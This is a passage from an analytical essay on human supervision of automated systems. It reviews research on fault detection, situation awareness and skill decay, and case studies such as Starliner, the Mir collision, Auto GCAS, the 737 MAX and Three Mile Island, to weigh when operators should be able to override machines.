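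Workload does not seem to be the main reason for the difference between the tracking task and the cockpit. A pilot who has to hold a course and a descent in gusty wind has little attention left for anything else, and Ephrath and Curry found that workload was highest when the pilot was flying and lowest when the pilot only monitored. But when they separated the two effects, whether the pilot was flying or monitoring had a larger effect than workload. In Wickens and Kessel's experiment, adding a side task did not remove the speed advantage of steering.

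The kind of fault probably matters more. In the tracking task, the machine began to respond differently, so anyone steering it had evidence immediately. In the landing study, the aircraft handled normally but drifted off course, by about 1.25 degrees to the side over 100 seconds or 0.35 degrees vertically over 30. When the pilot was flying by hand, the fault was in the flight director, a marker that shows where to point the aircraft. A pilot who followed the marker perfectly would steer the wrong path, and every correction would look right. To discover the fault, the pilot had to check the marker against other instruments, which is easier for someone who does not have to follow it. Wickens and Kessel also point out that a gradual drift does not require the pilot to steer in a new way, so the pilot's hand movements provide little or no warning.

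Gawron quotes a rule from Rouse (1981) that fits both sets of results. Controlling a machine helps a person notice a fault if it provides cues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise it only adds work. The type of second task matters too. In a 1980 experiment that Gawron describes, mental arithmetic made people worse at noticing faults while watching, whereas a second tracking task made them worse while steering.

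*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic faults. Twenty airline and commercial pilots flew a moving simulator of a small twin-engined aircraft. In one scenario an engine gradually lost power, and in the other ice built up and made the nose rise. Each pilot flew both scenarios by hand and on autopilot, mixed with other flights to make the faults harder to predict. The table shows how long the pilots took to mention a problem, with standard deviations in brackets.

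| Fault | By hand | On autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | 20.8 s (7.6) | 20.4 s (9.2) |
| Ice | 69.8 s (15.1) | 77.7 s (15.0) |

The mode of control made no difference to how quickly pilots found the engine fault, but it did change how they found it. On autopilot, thirteen of the twenty pilots first noticed a falling engine gauge, while by hand, thirteen first noticed the aircraft rolling and turning. Pilots flying by hand found the ice eight seconds faster, a difference of about half a standard deviation that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

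No gauge showed the ice. The autopilot compensated by pushing the control column forward, and twelve pilots noticed the column moving. The other eight realised that something was wrong only when the aircraft began to stall. Two pilots who were flying by hand also didn't realise until then, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without noticing. Manual control can therefore hide a slow fault in the same way an autopilot does.

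Pilots who kept their hands on the column while the autopilot was flying noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than those who did not. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more watchful ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Newer aircraft often have controls that stay still when the autopilot acts, so pilots can't feel its inputs by holding them.

### Rare faults and long watches

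Watching for faults was easier in these experiments than in most real jobs. Wickens and Kessel's students knew that a fault would come every half minute or so, and the Dutch pilots' flights lasted about ten minutes each. A real supervisor may wait months for a fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening.

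Boredom is part of the difficulty, but rare faults also change what an alert person should do. When Wickens and Kessel's students watched with no side task, they noticed 69 per cent of the changes and gave false alarms in 14 per cent of the quiet intervals. Someone equally good, watching a machine that develops a fault once in every 1,000 six-second intervals (100 minutes), would raise about 140 false alarms for each fault, and only one alarm in 200 would be real. Nobody could keep stopping a machine that often, so a sensible supervisor would wait for stronger evidence, and would therefore react later and miss more faults.

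Gawron describes similar results from experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996), in which people performed two tasks by hand while also looking out for engine malfunctions. They detected 70 per cent of the malfunctions when they had full responsibility for the engine task, but less than 40 per cent when they only monitored an automatic system doing it. Pilots monitoring the system did better but still detected less than 60 per cent. The more reliable the automatic system was, the fewer of its failures people noticed.

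Some failures are also much harder to notice than others. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, also in Gawron's review, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft away. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice the first kind and 7.2 seconds to notice the second. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

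Bainbridge agrees that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely events. But after months without trouble, the operator probably won't notice if the alarm stops working. The traditional remedy was to make operators write down readings at intervals, but she points out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

### Out of the loop

A supervisor may see that something has failed without knowing what state the system is in. Human factors specialists call such an operator *out of the loop*. The operator has lost *situation awareness*, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

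In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people perform a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, which later failed. Poor situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and people's awareness depended considerably on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the poor awareness was the change from working out the answer to receiving it passively.

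An experiment with thirty maritime students, which Gawron also reviews, supports this conclusion. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave the students one of two aids for diagnosing faults in a ship's systems. One aid required students to enter readings from the affected parts before it gave advice, while the other was fully automatic. Both gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the experimenters removed both aids, the students who had entered readings also approached new problems more systematically, so the effort of entering them seems to have been useful.

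Automation can also leave a person free to think. Bainbridge cites a simulator study in which pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when the weather was abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling it. In emergencies involving the aircraft, they planned more, because they did not have to fly at the same time. An operator may therefore understand the part of the job the machine does less well, but understand the rest better.

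*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, examines which functions a machine can take over before the operator loses track of what is happening. It divides a task into monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. People benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen action, but only while everything worked. After a failure, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves.

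*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined eighteen experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance after a failure. These harms were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

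Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for this trade-off with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room and did not find it. They argued in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that conclusions from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to such work. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had no measure of routine performance and perhaps too few operators to detect an effect. They added that the operators' own ratings had shown some of the expected pattern.

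I think both sides have a point. Failing to find an effect in a small group is weak evidence that there is none. But a licensed operator who knows the plant, works in a crew and has rehearsed emergencies for years is very different from a student who learned a computer task that morning. Moray warned in 1980 that there was very little direct research on supervisory control and that much of the advice extrapolated from simpler laboratory studies. The trade-off is well supported for people with little training, but its size in professional crews is uncertain.

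### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Operators who notice a fault in time still need the skill to deal with it. Bainbridge argued that automation gradually causes them to lose this skill. Most of her examples come from process industries such as chemical plants, and some come from aviation.

Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together well.

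Taking over requires skill with the controls. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting quickly and smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible. Inexperienced operators overshoot the target, and the plant swings back and forth around it. Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to correct and when. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore control the plant like an inexperienced one.

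The crossover model shows how a small loss of timing could have this effect. A practised person with a total delay of 0.2 seconds can correct at a frequency of 3.9 radians per second and keep a phase margin of 45 degrees. If lack of practice lengthens the delay to 0.3 seconds and the person still corrects as strongly, the margin falls to about 23 degrees and the machine takes longer to settle after each disturbance. At 0.4 seconds the margin is zero, and the swings never die away. These delays are illustrative, and most chemical plants respond far more slowly, but an operator who misjudges a slow plant's timing can make it swing for the same reason.

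An operator who is out of practice also has to make a change and wait for the result, whereas a skilled one would know in advance what to do. If the plant then behaves strangely, the operator cannot easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction caused it. Fixing a bad correction is extra work. Because the plant is already behaving abnormally, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

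Besides handling the controls, the operator has to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge gives two reasons why this ability fades. People retrieve knowledge less easily the less often they use it. It also develops only when they use it and see whether it works, so a classroom course without practical exercises cannot replace experience. She reports a worry that the first automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

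Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly has no time to prepare this way and can act only on minimal information.

The operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because a computer following fully specified rules applies them faster, and takes more into account, than a person can. The operator can only judge in general whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. So the more clearly premise 2 is true, the harder it is for the supervisor to do what premise 4 requires.

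Bainbridge thought the job was also one of the worst kinds, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility, but gives people no chance to learn or keep the skills it requires. She knew of one automated plant whose operators went back to running it by hand at night unless managers stayed on site.

### Which skills fade

Most of this argument rested on general facts about skill and memory. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the argument's conclusion by having sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

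The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

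This supports Bainbridge on knowledge and reasoning but not, for these pilots, on handling the controls. Airline pilots normally fly at least part of each take-off and landing by hand, and these pilots had flown by hand for many hours before joining an airline, so their handling skills may be unusually durable. The study could not show how much skill any pilot had lost, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. It also could not show whether inattention had caused the loss, because it measured mind-wandering and performance at the same time.

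More recently, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. If the system did cause it, a skill that people use every working day can weaken within months. The doctors still steered the instrument by hand, but their ability to search an image seems to have weakened, and searching images is also much of what a supervisor does.

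### Rules on flying by hand

Pilots can keep up their manual flying skills only if their airline allows it. At an industry meeting reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that pilots had to be ready to deal with any malfunction by flying manually, but normally had to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing, with few or no procedures to help them stay in practice. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, replied that specialists had recognised the problem since 1996.

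In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, for example when the crew is not busy. The European regulator issued similar advice the same year. A 2022 FAA circular on managing the flight path again recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights.

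Airlines can decide how far to follow this advice, but since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in manoeuvres that include slow flight by hand, flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading, and recovery when the aircraft has rolled or pitched too far.

If Casner and colleagues are right about which skills fade, the way pilots practise matters as much as how often. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but follows the flight director along a route on a map display is mainly practising handling the aircraft. To practise the skills that were weakest in the 747 simulator, the pilot would also have to fly without some of those displays and work out the aircraft's position and the next step unaided. This is safer in a simulator or on a quiet flight in clear weather.

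### Better feedback

Some critics accept that supervisors lose track of what is going on but dispute the cause. Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the cause is poor feedback. He imagines a captain who hands control to either an autopilot or the first officer, and who is equally out of the loop in both cases. If the aircraft slowly became unbalanced, the first officer would probably mention that it needed more and more correction, while the autopilot would keep compensating, without alerting the captain, until it no longer could.

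He proposes automatic equipment that reports, in a natural way, when it is working harder than usual. This would help with the kind of fault that eight of the Dutch pilots noticed only at the stall. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements in the readings, because a controller that keeps correcting a fault also hides it. She thought such systems should fail obviously rather than get gradually worse.

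Better feedback would also help supervisors catch their own mistakes. Bainbridge notes that people who control a machine by hand often see the result within seconds and correct their errors. When they set up automatic equipment, they make the same types of error but may get no such feedback. For example, when the subjects at MIT pressed the wrong button, the block moved smoothly to the wrong bucket.

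Norman supports his case with a United Airlines simulator study that involved no automation. Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach to land. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Norman concludes that automation cannot be the cause of such delays, since they also happen between two people. The study also supports the conclusion that monitoring is difficult whether a person or a machine is flying.

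Norman acknowledged that the information is often already there. Many autopilots move the pilot's own controls as they compensate, so an attentive crew can see or feel the compensation. A display that merely adds information may also go unnoticed. Norman said that nobody yet knew how to present feedback properly, and he was sure only that adding more alarms was the wrong way. Bainbridge had a related doubt about screens that show the correct value beside the actual one. Operators will not keep looking at them if the computer almost never fails, and a computer that can calculate the correct value could do the comparison itself.

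### Automation that hardly ever fails

A designer could also try to make the automatic system so reliable that a takeover is almost never necessary. Against this stands the finding that people notice fewer failures as a system becomes more reliable. But fewer failures also leave fewer to miss. If a system fails f times in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor notices a proportion p of the failures, then

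missed failures in 10,000 hours = f × (1 − p).

Suppose a system fails ten times in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor notices 70 per cent of the failures and misses three. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, but the supervisor becomes less attentive and notices only 40 per cent. The expected number of missed failures in 10,000 hours falls from 3 to 0.6. If the supervisor had originally noticed 95 per cent, however, the number would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

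Making a system ten times more reliable can therefore do harm only if its supervisor used to miss fewer than one failure in ten. Some supervisors in the experiments above did miss that few, including the pilots in the landing study and those whose autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off course. But pilots missed 18 per cent of the failures in which the autopilot simply stopped working, and people monitoring the automatic engine task missed most of the malfunctions. This calculation assumes that all failures are equally serious, but those that remain after years of improvement may be the strangest and hardest to handle.

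Bainbridge would choose between an automatic and a human response according to how fast the failure develops and how costly it is to stop the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, an automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. If the process can run on safely for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so a person or an automatic system has to keep it stable while the operator deals with the fault.

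### Practice in a simulator

When a failure leaves the operator some time to respond, but not much, Bainbridge recommends responses practised until they are almost automatic. This requires frequent sessions on a simulator that reproduces the plant accurately. A very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process. Pictures of the control panel can teach operators to recognise only those faults that show in steady readings. To learn to recognise a fault from the way readings change, they need a simulator that shows those changes.

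Training of this kind is expensive, and a company with a very reliable plant may see little reason to pay for it. Yet the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony. Where alarms are frequent, operators' normal work gives them plenty of practice at thinking about the process.

A simulator also contains only the faults that somebody has thought of. To prepare operators for other faults, Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and surprising trainees with rare events that only the trainer knows about. She thinks written procedures alone are inadequate, because they cannot cover every possibility and the operator has to fill the gaps. She calls it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

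## Unforeseen situations: manual takeover, override and final authority

Premise 5, that people handle unforeseen situations better than machines do, is the usual reason for letting a person overrule an automatic controller. But people also overrule controllers in foreseen situations, and sometimes when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a heating system holds a house at 20 degrees, and the owner opens every window to clear the smoke from a burnt pan. The boiler runs at full power while the heat escapes outside. The controller is working as designed, but the designer did not anticipate this situation, so the owner is right to switch it off. If instead the temperature sensor breaks and the boiler never stops, that is an ordinary failure, which a designer can foresee and guard against with a second sensor. And if the radiators are cold because the house is already warm enough, but the owner thinks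 the boiler has broken and turns it up, the system is working correctly and the owner is mistaken.

Only the smoke case tests premise 5. A broken sensor tests whether the supervisor can notice a failure and take over, which is premise 4. A mistaken belief is a reason to restrict the power to override. In an emergency, people often cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

### An accident without a procedure

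In July 1989 the rear engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and cut all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots with no working control surfaces. The manufacturer and the regulator had considered this so unlikely that no procedure for it existed. With help from a training pilot travelling as a passenger, the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote in its 1990 report that the crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations.

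This is about as clear a case for premise 5 as exists, because the automatic systems of the time could not handle the failure, but it is only one case. In 1985 the crew of a Japan Air Lines 747 also lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines for about half an hour before the aircraft hit a mountain, killing 520 people.

After the Sioux City crash, NASA engineers wrote a program that steered by engine thrust alone. In August 1995 it landed an MD-11, an airliner similar to the DC-10 that had crashed. A person's advantage over automation in an unforeseen situation may therefore last only until engineers write a program to handle it.

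### Starliner: a takeover that helped

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft normally flies itself. On 6 June 2024, as it approached the International Space Station on its first flight with a crew, its software shut off five thrusters that were not performing as expected. NASA's investigators found that the spacecraft could no longer move forward towards the station and had poorer control of pitch and yaw, so it could not dock in that state (*We failed them*, The Space Review, summarising their 2026 report).

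The commander, Butch Wilmore, manually held the spacecraft about 200 metres from the station while teams on the ground test-fired the thrusters. NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* reports that the tests allowed the teams to switch four of the five thrusters back on. The automatic system then resumed control and docked the spacecraft.

Hand flying gave the teams time, but the docking also depended on their decision to reconsider the thrusters that the software had ruled out. A controller that kept to its criteria would have left them off. In a letter to staff reproduced by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that "flight rules were appropriately challenged" and that the outcome could have been very different if the thrusters had not recovered.

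On the day, Boeing's programme manager said that the thrusters all appeared to be firing normally, according to CBS News' *Boeing's Starliner successfully docks with space station after challenging rendezvous* (2024). But the 2026 investigation found physical faults, so the software had not simply been too strict. According to SpaceQ (2026), the most probable causes included oxidiser vaporising in the lines and Teflon parts bulging into the valves. The teams were therefore taking a risk with damaged thrusters, but the investigators approved of the decision because backing away or returning to Earth at once could have made the damage worse.

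The case supports premise 5 less than it seems to. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, so NASA knew of the problem and had accepted the risk. Nobody knows whether the computer would have held position as well as Wilmore did. Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) reports Wilmore's opinion that the spacecraft handled impressively even with five thrusters off, which suggests that holding it still was not the hardest part of the rescue.

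### Mir: control by hand, and a collision

On 25 June 1997 a Progress supply ship hit the Russian space station Mir while the station's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by remote control. *Collision in Space* (Ellis, 2000) examines the human factors in the accident. Kurs, the radar system that normally docked these ships automatically, had not failed. But it came from Ukraine, and its price rose steeply after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russian controllers wanted to know whether Toru, a manual backup, could replace it.

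Crews had previously used Toru only for the last 200 metres. In a test in March, Tsibliyev took control of another ship 8 kilometres away but got no television picture from it. The ship missed the station by what the crew guessed was 30 to 200 metres. Controllers suspected that the radar had interfered with the picture, so they repeated the test in June with the radar off, which left Tsibliyev without any reading of distance or speed.

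He had to judge the speed from how fast Mir grew on the screen. The size of an image is inversely proportional to distance, so

fractional growth of the image per second = closing speed ÷ distance.

Tsibliyev took over at 6 kilometres, where the ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5. The station's image would therefore grow by 7.0 per cent in the first minute instead of 5.3. He had to see that difference on a poor television picture, with clouds moving behind the station. At 250 metres and 4 metres a second, the image grows by 1.6 per cent every second, which is easy to see, but by then there is little time to brake.

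A minute before the impact, Tsibliyev realised that the ship was moving too fast. He braked and steered to one side, but the ship struck the station at about 3 metres a second. Simulations after the crash showed that many other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, as would making no manoeuvre at all.

Ellis does not blame this on Tsibliyev's clumsiness. Tsibliyev had had two days of rest in four months and had last practised on a simulator four months earlier. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in simulators, some missed the docking port and some hit the station. Only one braked successfully, partly by ignoring the instructions. Many of those simulations, however, made the ship harder to control than it had really been. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* concludes that managers should analyse how a new system can fail and prepare backup plans.

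The same crew then saved the station. The flight engineer had seen through a window which module the ship hit. The crew cut and disconnected the cables that ran through that module's hatch and sealed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision, when they had an estimated 28 minutes before they would have had to leave. Clearing a hatch of improvised cabling is better evidence for premise 5 than the docking, because docking was a well-understood task that a machine already did reliably.

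### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

Ground collisions account for about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. They can happen when the pilot loses consciousness, becomes disoriented or concentrates too long on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these accidents. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react to a prompt, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

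Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn at more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft automatically pulled out of the dive.

The designers required the system to do no harm, to stay out of the way of the pilot's work, and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. It will therefore fail to prevent some collisions rather than cause an accident or disrupt a low-level attack. It acts at the last instant, when a pilot has almost no good reason to be in that position. A conscious pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick.

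When the system had saved four pilots, the Air Force expected it to save ten over the F-16's remaining service. Wetsig reports that it had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* later reported 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The forecast may have been too cautious, or the Air Force may have credited the system with some recoveries that a pilot would have managed alone. The student who blacked out is a strong case for crediting the system, because he could not have recovered in time.

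Such rescues show that keeping a person in charge at every moment can lead to deaths when the hazard is well understood and there are only seconds left. They don't count against premise 5, because the ground is the most foreseeable hazard in aviation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic system that overrides the pilot can also cause a crash. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose higher when the plane met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS acted during manual flight without alerting the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor on one side of the nose.

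On 29 October 2018, that sensor read 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) says the captain used the switches on his control wheel to bring the nose back up more than twenty times. Each time, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. The captain then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

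A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and flew safely to Jakarta by hand. Judged by that flight alone, the pilots' power to override would seem an adequate safeguard.

In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They restored the power and MCAS acted again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

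The pilots on all three flights had the authority to overrule MCAS but lacked the knowledge, the time or the physical strength to use it, so the accidents were not simply a contest between human and machine control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from tilting the tail nose-down, but MCAS bypassed that safeguard. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement, and had not tested how they would cope with the other alarms that a false sensor reading sets off.

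Before the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required its MCAS flight-control software to compare readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once each time the angle became too high. The agency also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that a pilot can always overcome it with the control column alone.

### Three Mile Island and Patriot

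The 737 MAX pilots were right that the automation was acting wrongly, but on 28 March 1979 the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania overrode automation that was working correctly. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reconstructed the accident the same year. A relief valve had opened to release excess pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water was escaping from the reactor. When a lamp in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

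About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced in roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw on a gauge that the water level was rising in one tank, the pressuriser, which they had been trained never to let fill completely. They believed the reactor had too much water. Within a few minutes they had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Nobody closed off the leak for over two hours, and about half the core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

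This probably did not seem reckless to the operators, who had a reading, a rule that applied to it and an automatic system that seemed to be making things worse. Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had made the same mistake in 1977, when their reactor was at low power, and no serious harm followed. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned colleagues about it afterwards, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

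Operators can also trust a machine that is wrong. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, examines air defence crews who changed from operating weapons to supervising them. Because ballistic missiles approach so quickly, the Patriot system can fire at them in a fully automatic mode while an operator monitors it. Hawley and colleagues write that it worked in both Gulf wars, but this is disputed for 1991. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that only about 9 per cent of engagements had the strongest evidence that a warhead was destroyed.

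They also report an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly aircraft, especially in 2003, because the system had misidentified what it was tracking. In one, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

The Patriot crew had the final decision, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system they were supposed to check. The reactor operators had been in a similar position with the lamp. In both cases the operators could overrule the machine but had no independent way to find out whether they should.

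### Counting rescues and mistakes

We could add many more cases to each side without learning whether people should be able to override machines, because the cases that become known are not a fair sample, as the table shows.

| What happens | What usually remains on record |
|---|---|
| A person overrules a faulty machine and prevents an accident | Sometimes a report, often nothing |
| A person overrules a sound machine and no harm follows | Almost nothing |
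| A person overrules a sound machine and causes an accident | A full investigation |
| A person leaves a faulty machine in control and an accident follows | A full investigation |

Accident reports therefore contain many human errors but few of the rescues that prevented an accident. Pilots' stories include many rescues and seldom mention needless interventions. The evidence on automatic systems is also uneven. The Air Force publishes the number of lives that Auto GCAS has saved, but the public figures on needless recoveries come mainly from testing. Shapiro counts 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in testing, but the testers had provoked those pull-ups on purpose.

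Even a complete count of accidents must be divided by a measure of exposure, such as hours flown, to give an accident rate. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the Auto GCAS programme for the Air Force in 2003, he found that the study he had received "did not have denominators". He added the hours flown and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

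In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to count how often pilots manage malfunctions successfully. Observers on ordinary airline flights had found that crews dealt with a malfunction on about 20 per cent of them. At that rate, pilots managed about 49 million malfunctions on roughly 244 million flights over ten years. There were 388 accidents in the same period. If human error caused 80 per cent of them, a common estimate, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for each accident they caused.

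That figure helps balance accident reports, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often crews save a flight. Most malfunctions are minor, and a flight on which the crew reset a faulty display would rarely have crashed if they hadn't. The figure also leaves out cases where a crew created a problem and then solved it.

Business forecasting has better data, because every override is recorded and can later be checked against the actual result. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could change the computer's figure. In three of the companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it.

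A large change probably means that the forecaster had information the computer lacked, such as a coming sales promotion. A small one may be little more than tinkering. This supports a narrow version of premise 5, that people add most when they have information the machine lacks. Forecasters have time to think and are not under fire, so the proportions may be quite different in a cockpit.

A full count would let designers compare the two kinds of override directly. Let b be the proportion of occasions on which the machine is wrong, h the proportion of those on which the person rightly overrules it, and f the proportion of the others on which the person overrules it needlessly. If a needed override prevents an average harm G and a needless one causes an average harm C, the power to override is worth having when

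**b × h × G > (1 − b) × f × C.**

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 10,000 occasions, and the operator catches 70 per cent of its errors but intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 other occasions. The operator will then make about 14 needless overrides for every needed one. The power to override is still worthwhile if a needed override prevents more than 14 times the harm that a needless one causes. At cruising altitude, disconnecting a healthy autopilot usually does very little harm, because the pilot just flies on. Turning off a reactor's emergency cooling can destroy the reactor. It might therefore be right to let operators override an autopilot but not emergency cooling, even if their judgement is equally good in both cases.

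### Who has the last word

Aircraft makers have argued about final authority since Airbus introduced the A320 in 1988. Its computers set hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets as much lift as the wing can safely give, but cannot stall the aircraft. The computers also prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g. Boeing's 777 and 787 also have computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but their limits are soft. When a 777 banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

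The case for soft limits, which the pilot can override, starts from the premise that no designer can list every emergency, so a pilot may need a maneuver that the computer would otherwise block. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, and landed in San Francisco. A limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery too slow. Supporters of hard limits can reply that an aircraft with them would not have rolled over.

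Another argument for letting pilots override the automation is based on responsibility. US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and allow the pilot to break other rules in an emergency. It seems unfair to hold pilots responsible for an aircraft when its computer can block their commands. This is a good reason not to blame them for the results of a blocked command, but it is a weaker argument about safety, because passengers care more about arriving safely than about who is to blame.

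The best argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened person act at once. A pilot who must avoid the ground can pull the stick fully back without working out how much the wing will bear. In 2009, Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 in the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that the limits had allowed him to pull the stick fully back without risk of a stall. It also found that a feature of the same software had damped his final pull, so the nose rose less than it could have and the aircraft hit the water harder.

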